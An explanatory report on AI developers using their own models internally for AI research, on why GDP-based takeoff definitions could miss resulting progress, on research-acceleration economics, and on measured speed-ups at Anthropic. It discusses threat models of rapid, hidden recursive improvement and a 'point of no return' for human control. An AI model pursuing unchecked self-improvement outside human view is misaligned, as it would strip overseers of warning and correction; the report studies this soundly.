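# Internal use of AI for AI research, and why economic statistics could miss the resulting progress

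## The scenario and the growth-based definitions of takeoff it challenges

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, often use a new model internally before customers can buy it. Much of this use is for AI research, such as writing code, running experiments, and producing training data for the next model. Some researchers think that if developers use most of the gains from AI to build better AI, the technology could eventually advance very fast while company revenue and national economic statistics barely change.

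Suppose a company finishes training a model that customers would pay several billion dollars a year to use. The company has a limited number of chips, and any chip serving customers is unavailable to its own researchers, who want to run thousands of copies of the model to write code and test ideas for its successor. Management decides that having the successor early is worth more than this year's sales, and keeps the model in-house. The successor is even better at research, so management faces the same choice again with more at stake. After a few rounds, the company has a system far more capable than anything on the market, but its accounts look like those of a middling software business with enormous costs.

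A milder version of this scenario has already happened. In September 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote that the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available outside the company. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jump in productivity brought some of the team's plans forward by six months. According to OpenAI figures in the same piece, by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day at the prices outside customers pay. This use matters here because no customer paid for it. But OpenAI later released Astra, and Sottiaux was describing products that would ship sooner, so the episode falls well short of the scenario, in which a company stops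 selling its best work.

### The terms

Internal deployment means the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company also sells it. Some writers use the term only for models that nobody outside the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that narrower usage and counts models used for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining the developer's core infrastructure. The wider definition is more useful here because a model sold to millions of people can still speed up its developer's research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a developer can keep a model to itself for a while or for the model's whole lifetime, and lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among models that appear to have been used internally before release.

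Research compute is the computing power a developer uses for experiments, training, data generation and AI agents doing research. Serving compute is what it uses to run models for customers. The distinction depends on use rather than hardware, so a chip running a model for a customer counts as research compute once an employee uses the same model on it for research.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a period. The total for all countries is gross world product, or world output. When a company uses an AI agent to help its own researchers, no sale takes place, and national accounts usually value such in-house research at what it cost, regardless of how much it turns out to be worth.

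Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from moderately useful to far beyond human ability. People have argued for years about whether it would take decades or days, for much of that time without an agreed definition of "fast".

### Christiano's criterion

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a growth-based definition in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if the one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling has finished. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a plain-language account of the debate that followed, quotes this criterion and a similar one that requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. It reports that Christiano, the leading defender of the slow view, still thought fast takeoff had about a one in three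 chance.

Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an unprecedented economic upheaval. Output would have to grow about 19 percent a year to double in four years, compared with roughly 3 percent in recent times. Christiano expected a slow takeoff to affect people sooner than a fast one, because weaker systems would be changing the world before the strongest ones arrived.

Economic output was an attractive measure because it adds up the effects of AI across every use, so nobody has to decide in advance which ability will matter most. Christiano also thought it was a good indicator of other large effects, including military advantage. The choice of output rested on the argument that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone can build a somewhat worse one that would already be very valuable. If a firm can raise a given sum to train a system that takes over the world, then six months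 earlier another firm would have found it profitable to raise half as much, train a system that merely transforms the world, and collect the profits in the meantime.

The internal-use scenario challenges the assumption that the earlier firm will collect profits, which it can do only if it sells something. If a developer prefers a better model next year to revenue this year, capability can rise smoothly without economic output rising with it.

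Whether a takeoff counts as slow can also depend on small differences in growth. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually and yet hardly register in GDP until just before it becomes transformative, because it starts as such a small part of the economy. A long reply there, apparently by Christiano, works through the simplest case, in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then starts when AI produces as much as people do, and the total goes from 2 units to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output had risen from about 1 percent of human output to 100 percent. That alone nearly doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

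If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do (total output rises from 1.125 units to 2.25). No four-year doubling has come before it, so takeoff is fast.

The reply lists several reasons to expect something slower than this toy model implies. People and AI systems will complement each other for a while, and computers and large experiments will not multiply as quickly as AI labor does. The reply also gives a reason to expect something faster, which bears directly on internal use. Almost all AI systems might work on AI research, whereas only a small minority of people do. If half of AI's output went back into AI research, progress would speed up noticeably once AI matched the work of millions of people, long before it matched billions. The writer had raised their probability of fast takeoff from 30 percent to between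 40 and 50 percent, with most of that close to the boundary with slow takeoff. They thought some ways of measuring output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how one values AI research against other mental work. This is a substantial concession, because a measure that depends on the price assigned to work nobody buys becomes unreliable if such work becomes the main thing AI does.

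### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, had made a more general attack. Kokotajlo, then doing research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, begins with the purpose of forecasting AI at all. What matters, on this view, is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It could come on the day a dangerous system goes into use, or years earlier if things go wrong by degrees. The argument then runs:

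1. Faster growth in world output would be an effect of new AI abilities. Other candidates, such as fusion power or space mining, look unlikely to cause it within twenty years.
2. A point of no return brought on by AI would be an effect of new AI abilities too, though perhaps of different ones.
3. Each effect follows its cause after a delay. For growth the delay could be several years, because firms have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. A political or military takeover might need less.
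4. The two events therefore coincide only if the relevant abilities arrive together and the delays are about equal. Anyone who uses growth as a proxy owes an argument for both.

This seems right, but it shows only that output could lag behind the events that matter, not that it will, and Kokotajlo calls the arguments inconclusive. The belief that the point of no return will probably come first rests on a list of scenarios, two of which resemble the internal-use scenario. In "hoarding tech", a cold war between superpowers keeps most of the world's best AI research off the market, so growth doesn't accelerate even though it could. In the "sonic boom", research tools improve so quickly that by the time one generation has lifted growth above 3 percent a year, several better generations exist, at least one of them dangerous. In the internal-use scenario, companies rather than superpowers withhold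 the technology, and it improves as quickly as in the sonic boom.

High cost can also keep an AI out of wide use, even if its developer has no wish to withhold it. Kokotajlo notes that new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems, and imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It would replace hardly any workers at that price, but a few uses would still be worth it, and designing a cheaper or better successor is an obvious candidate.

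Christiano's main answer, which Kokotajlo reports in a later review of the post, was that AI products will have far shorter development cycles than older technologies, so a developer could put a system to work across the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. This is a good reply to the sonic boom, since software can reach customers quickly, but a weaker reply to hoarding, where the owner does not want to deliver. When Kokotajlo asked for odds on such scenarios, Christiano guessed perhaps 5 percent for hoarding, but warned that the numbers were made up on the spot. Christiano's argument against hoarding relied on competition, since a hoarder would need a very large lead to stay ahead of a rival country that used the technology to grow. Another participant replied that this depends on whether deploying one unit of research brings in the resources for more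 than one further unit, and that deployment may also show competitors how the technology works. The scenario's plausibility therefore depends partly on whether a developer can do without the revenue from deployment.

Kokotajlo later accepted that the industrial revolution supports his argument less than he had first claimed. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* observes that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, while growth in world output picked up in earnest only around 1850, so the decisive events came before the statistics moved. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, a reply that is again evidently Christiano's disputes the timing, arguing that growth in the leading region was already abnormal by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14 percent a year, a rate that doubles a population in 500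 years. Sustained from 5000 BC to 1000 AD, that rate would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times, whereas the usual rough estimates are nearer 50. Kokotajlo also agreed that GDP in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output.

In a comment on the original, Matthew Barnett gave evidence that supports Kokotajlo's side. Economists who study general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and the computer, find that these technologies can reduce output at first, because firms bear the costs of reorganizing before they see the benefits. A lag between a technology and the growth it produces is therefore normal, even when the technology isn't secret.

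Kokotajlo proposes setting GDP aside and calling a takeoff slower to the extent that five conditions hold before the first potential point of no return: smaller failures give warning, the AI systems involved are diverse, people are widely alarmed about the risk, progress is spread over many projects, and the world has already become visibly strange. A commenter, Ofer, suggested adding foreseeability, meaning that nobody builds an AI with a transformative ability when most influential actors think such an AI is very unlikely to appear within a year. None of these conditions is easy to measure, but internal use directly affects several of them, since outsiders cannot take warning from a system they do not know about.

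### Three versions of the scenario

People who worry about internal use do not all have the same thing in mind, and evidence against one version can leave another untouched.

In the **strong version**, developers withhold their best models and earn almost nothing from them. They may do this for competitive reasons. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies have strong incentives to keep their most capable systems for work too strategically important or too risky to expose outside the company, and cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Developers may also withhold models out of caution. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI fear some unreleased models are too dangerous to release. Although employees'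 fears are not a management decision, they show that a company could end up in the strong version without having planned to.

In the **middle version**, developers use their best models internally first and most heavily, and the models they sell lag behind. This can be true even if a developer never sells its top model. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, expected developers to keep a large base model to themselves and make cheaper models for customers by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. The developer would then earn money from the large model without selling access to it. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected the models to stay internal and 20 percent expected public release.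 With so few participants, these figures show what some researchers find plausible but are weak evidence of what companies will do.

In the **weak version**, developers sell their best models without much delay, but economic statistics don't capture how much capability has grown. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* gives one possible reason: governments may keep AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine, so very strong tools could exist without making everyone rich. A commenter on the post suggested looking for other metrics, and asked which ones would have shown computers replacing typists, a change that GDP did not single out. The weak version doesn't require hidden models, and it is the easiest of the three to believe.

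| Version | Revenue | Investment | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Small beside capability; comes from older or weaker models | Very large, with the money coming from investors, a parent company or a state | Close to its old trend, apart from spending on chips and data centers |
| Middle | Grows fast but trails what the company has inside | Very large, partly covered by sales | Rises late; a model's effect arrives when its successor is already at work |
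| Weak | Grows fast, with little delay | Large, increasingly covered by sales | Rises by less than capability does |

GDP may stay near its trend for years in both the strong version and the weak one, so GDP alone cannot distinguish them. Revenue can, because a company that withholds its best work should earn little from it.

The versions also affect Christiano's criterion differently. Take the earlier example, in which AI output triples every year, and suppose developers always sell a model exactly one year after they start to use it. The models on the market then follow the same curve a year late, so the criterion still classifies the takeoff as slow. But it gives a year less warning, because when the four-year doubling is complete, the systems inside the companies are already about three times as productive as the ones that produced it. If developers instead held everything back for several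 years and then released it at once, economic output could go directly from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling. The criterion would classify that as a fast takeoff, even though the technology had improved at a steady rate throughout.

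## How AI used inside a developer speeds up research

In the internal-use scenario, a developer gives up sales in exchange for faster research. Much of AI research consists of small trials. Someone has an idea for a better training method, writes the code, and trains one small model with the change and another without it. The code often needs debugging. If the change helps, researchers try it at a larger scale, and a method that keeps helping becomes part of the next big training run. AI agents can do some of the work at every step. They propose ideas, write and debug code, run experiments, grade the results, and write practice problems for the next model. If the resulting model is better at research, it does more of the work in the next round.

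*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives an early example. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. People often call this kind of feedback recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that some writers use the phrase for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. The scenario depends on how strong the feedback is.

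No step in the loop requires an outside customer, though somebody has to pay for the chips, the electricity and the staff. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in a set of economic models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their model with separate "narrow" and "broad" abilities, software progress depends on how good AI is at improving software. AI's ability at other work determines its effect on economic output but isn't part of the condition for accelerating software progress. They also think an acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow skills, such as optimizing code, where a computer can check the result. GDP might then barely move, even without secrecy, because few customers would need the abilities that were improving fastest.

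Sales still help, because revenue pays for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the software loop. When they set the effect of AI on output to zero, the software loop remains. A developer that sells nothing therefore loses only part of the feedback.

### A worked example

Suppose AI makes the tasks that take up 80 percent of research time ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take ten weeks would then take 0.8 weeks for the faster tasks and 2 weeks for the rest, or 2.8 weeks in all, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take two weeks, so research could never go more than five times as fast.

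Waiting for experiments limits the speed-up. Suppose the project took twenty weeks without AI, ten of them work and ten spent waiting for experiments to run on a fixed number of chips. AI cuts the work to 2.8 weeks but doesn't shorten the wait, so the project takes 12.8 weeks and the speed-up is only about 1.6 times. If AI did all of the work instantly, including the 20 percent it cannot do today, the project would be twice as fast. An engineer at this company could truthfully report doing most tasks ten times faster while the company's research was only about 1.6 times as fast.

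Both calculations assume that every project needs the same tasks in the same proportions. But researchers can do more of the tasks that AI has made easier, for instance by spending far more effort on choosing an experiment before they run it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula that lets tasks partly replace one another. When AI does 80 percent of tasks, the formula gives the same ceiling of five if tasks cannot replace one another at all. With Tadepalli's central value for how easily they can, the ceiling is about 62. Since nobody has measured that value well for AI research, a company could know what share of its tasks it has automated and still not know how far its research could speed up.

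### The research production function

The worked example describes a single step. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on whether better AI can outrun the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Economists usually study this with a version of a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. In Whitfill and Wu's notation, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

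Here A is software efficiency, so if A doubles, a developer can reach the same ability with half the training compute. As a simple measure, Cunningham and colleagues note that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. L is research labor, K is the computing power available for experiments, and F combines L and K into a single quantity of research effort. θ is a constant.

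The argument depends on the exponents λ and φ. λ is at most 1, and lower values mean that researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the progress. φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1, the same effort brings smaller percentage gains as software improves. This usually happens in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and there are obvious reasons to expect it in AI. For example, a developer can remove duplicated text from its training data only once.

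With human researchers alone, steady progress then requires more and more people. AI changes this because more efficient software also lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips. Set experiments aside for a moment, and suppose AI does all the research labor, so that L doubles whenever A doubles. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1). It rises over time, with no new hardware, if

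φ + λ > 1, or equivalently r = λ/(1 − φ) > 1

The number r is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above 1, each round of progress supplies more than enough research effort to produce the next.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5, so r is 1.2. A doubling of software efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which on its own would make progress 52 percent faster. But the remaining problems are harder, which reduces the net gain to 7 percent. If the first doubling takes six months, then ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take 45 months instead of the 60 they would take at a constant pace. The acceleration is self-sustaining but gradual. If φ is 0.2 instead, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last.

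Tadepalli collects published estimates of r, based on how fast algorithms improved as research effort grew. The central estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 or 1.3 for computer vision, and 1.9 for language models. Most of the uncertainty ranges include 1, so the historical record is compatible with both acceleration and a gradual slowdown.

### From takeoff forecasts to a software-only explosion

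Tom Davidson brought these ideas into takeoff forecasting in a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The report measures progress in "effective compute", which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Davidson guessed that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as one able to do 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value. In his model's best-guess run, crossing that gap took about twelve years without help from AI and about five with it.

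In Davidson's model of the whole economy, AI sped up chip design as well as software research, and it raised GDP, which paid for larger training runs. Davidson assumed no delay between developing an AI and using it. Even so, the longer *Takeoff speeds report* separates "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff" and warns that GDP could diverge strongly from AI ability. In its growth model, an unlimited supply of cognitive labor raises GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed, because cognitive labor can't replace physical inputs, such as those needed to build a house.

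*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, or expands chip production. The two chip loops involve chipmakers and factories, so economic statistics would record at least some of the activity. The software loop can happen inside one company because it needs only the chips a developer already has.

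In 2025 Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in a report for Forethought, a research group, that full automation of AI research could set off a "software intelligence explosion", in which this loop keeps accelerating progress without additional hardware. They put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, then accounted for the initial jump in speed when full automation arrives, the penalty for parallel work, and the distance to the physical limits of software. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years of progress in one. The initial jump matters a great deal because a loop only slightly above the threshold takes years to build up much speed by itself, as the arithmetic for r = 1.2 shows.

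### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

The condition so far leaves out K. Critics of the software explosion hypothesis say this is the crucial omission, because researchers need experiments to learn which training methods work. A million brilliant AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might soon be waiting for experiments to finish.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labor can take the place of compute. The standard formula for research effort is

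F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, research speed has a ceiling that no amount of labor can break, and at σ = 0 extra labor is useless without extra compute. At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), which has no ceiling but still gives diminishing returns to labor.

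The table shows research effort relative to its starting level when compute stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

| σ | ρ | Labor × 1,000 | Labor × 1,000,000 | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

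The research group Epoch AI based the objection on an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research resembles manufacturing in this respect, a millionfold increase in AI labor would make research less than six times as fast, and nearly all of that gain would come from the first thousandfold increase.

The condition for self-sustaining progress also depends on σ. Whitfill and Wu show that φ + λ > 1 is enough only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the condition becomes φ > 1, which would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could already produce an explosion without AI, and few people believe that. At σ = 1 the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, so heavy reliance on compute can stop the acceleration even without a ceiling. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Whitfill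 estimate that compute has a weight of about two-thirds in a frontier developer's research. That cuts the returns to labor alone by a factor of three and puts them below the threshold.

### What the data can and cannot settle

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that would suggest compute and researchers are good substitutes. The simplest version of the analysis gives σ = 2.58, well above the threshold.

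But frontier models also became much larger, so a realistic experiment required more compute. The second version therefore counts the near-frontier experiments a company can run, rather than its raw computing power. The resulting estimate is σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labor and experiments have to grow together. The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether research is assumed to need raw computing power or near-frontier experiments.

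Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on experiment compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in every company and year, which is the quantity the second version is meant to study. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate "could be badly wrong". In the first version, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculate compute prices differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

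Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economic estimates from other industries exaggerate the compute bottleneck. The estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Over longer periods, estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) tend to move toward 1, apparently because firms reorganize production around whichever input has become abundant, which AIs doing research might do in days.

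Davidson's most persuasive argument is that a low ceiling seems implausible in practice. If σ were 0.7, trillions of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as it is today. Yet they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn more from small models and optimize every part of the system. Davidson finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold doubtful, which implies that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. This judgment is informed by conversations with AI researchers, and a skeptic can still accept the low ceiling.

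Another reply is that the supply of experiments isn't fixed, because better software lets the same chips run more of them. If training becomes twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. The skeptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson responds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade without slowing progress. This weakens the strictest version of the objection. But total compute grew enormously over the same decade, so the record cannot show what would have happened if compute had stayed fixed.

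Training compute could also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that many improvements in algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. If this is true of algorithms in general, software progress on fixed hardware could stall however many ideas AI produces. The pattern may instead reflect what researchers were looking for while their computing power was growing. A developer with fixed hardware would have reason to look for methods that work well in smaller runs.

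The disagreement over σ matters less in the early stages. In the twenty-week project, AI made the labor 3.6 times as productive. With equal weights on labor and compute, the formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.7 at σ = 0.71, 1.9 at σ = 1 and 2.1 at σ = 2.58. The gain disappears only if σ is close to zero. The estimates diverge widely once AI labor has grown by a factor of thousands, so modest speed-ups may be weak evidence about later ones. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could multiply effective compute by at least 100,000 within a year, despite compute bottlenecks.

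### Estimates from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues offer a different test, which doesn't require choosing a value for σ. They ask how much each improvement in AI raises research effort, and measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. By their rough calculation, acceleration sustains itself if one extra point on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

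To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from a later model. Spread over 16 points on the index, that is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold over the same 16 points. The researchers think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. But 9 percent is an average, so if the early improvements contributed almost nothing, the latest ones must have contributed more. In a note on the paper, METR calls the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain in the loop, and says the evidence cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

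One experiment suggests that adding more AI labor may speed up research less than simple models assume. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. More copies of the same agent didn't supply the ideas it lacked. Improvements by people cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed, and their returns fell much more slowly than the agents' did.

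Tadepalli builds this distinction into the theory. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress:

- **Capability** is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually hold everything back.
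- **Efficiency** is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

For acceleration to be self-sustaining, the returns to capability and to efficiency must each exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so the cost of running AI looks like the tighter constraint. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations. As Tadepalli stresses, this is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because the simulations draw on weak data from different periods, and published estimates of efficiency growth differ by up to a factor of ten. The model omits the compute used for experiments, which makes it too optimistic if experiments are a serious bottleneck. It also omits the possibility that AI becomes much better than any person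 at choosing what to research, which may make it too pessimistic.

The internal-use scenario could happen even if the threshold isn't reached. The conditions describe progress with fixed hardware and staff, but real developers keep adding both. A model that doubles the speed of research, with no further acceleration, could still be worth more to the company when used internally than when sold. The threshold matters most for the strong version of the scenario, in which the benefit to research has to keep outweighing the lost sales.

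The speed of progress also depends on how long each round of the loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that progress cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero, though it could still grow faster than exponentially. A developer can use better code the same day, but a better model must first be trained and tested. If that takes three months, and the developer sells each model a year after first using it, customers will always be four generations behind the developer.

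## Measured speed-ups inside AI companies

For a long time, outsiders trying to judge how much a company's AI speeds up its own research had little to go on except staff surveys and counts of computer code. In November 2026 METR published a better measurement, based on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, although the public part of the evidence allows a wide range of answers. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up when it examined its own progress.

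### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A small team produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work at Anthropic occupied the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff between mid-August and late October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not test the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

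The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score described earlier. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. In the main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards.

METR also had scores for unreleased models, which it could place on the timeline by the day most Anthropic employees got access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with progress at the old pace before and after. The internal models rule out that explanation, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. Someone who watched only Anthropic's product launches would have underestimated the company's progress, as the middle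 version of the scenario predicts.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

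The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. Other assumptions, such as those about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. An unusually slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

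METR's confidence in a figure near two therefore depends partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and the team was not unanimous even with that evidence. Some acceleration looks likely from the public data alone, but its size is very uncertain.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. The team is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

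Interviewees gave different explanations for the speed-up. One researcher told METR that some experiments never used to happen because coding up an idea took a day or two, but that with AI people now test many more of their ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combines METR's two central guesses into an estimated 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This assumes that the causes of the speed-up multiply (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7). If they add instead, the figure is 1.8. The difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, but 1.7 is more relevant than 2 to the internal-use scenario because it excludes speed-ups from other causes.

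Progress has also sped up before for reasons that had little to do with automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. A new way of training models can apparently produce an acceleration as large as the one METR found, so a steeper trend alone is not enough to identify the cause.

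### The August risk report

Three months earlier, in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up of just below two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic still considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

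The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The change must also plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to more compute or other inputs.

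METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by then, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement.

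On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A few days earlier, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, had concluded that the observed progress was already enough to meet it.

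### What a doubling implies for researchers

If AI has doubled the pace at which models improve, it must have made the researchers themselves much more than twice as productive. Cotra works this out in three steps:

1. Better models come from better software and from more training compute. Suppose each supplied half of past progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. Software must then improve three times as fast to double the total. If software supplied two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.
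2. Software progress needs both labor and compute for experiments. If the two have equal weight and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, research speed rises with the square root of labor. Labor must then become four to nine times as productive.
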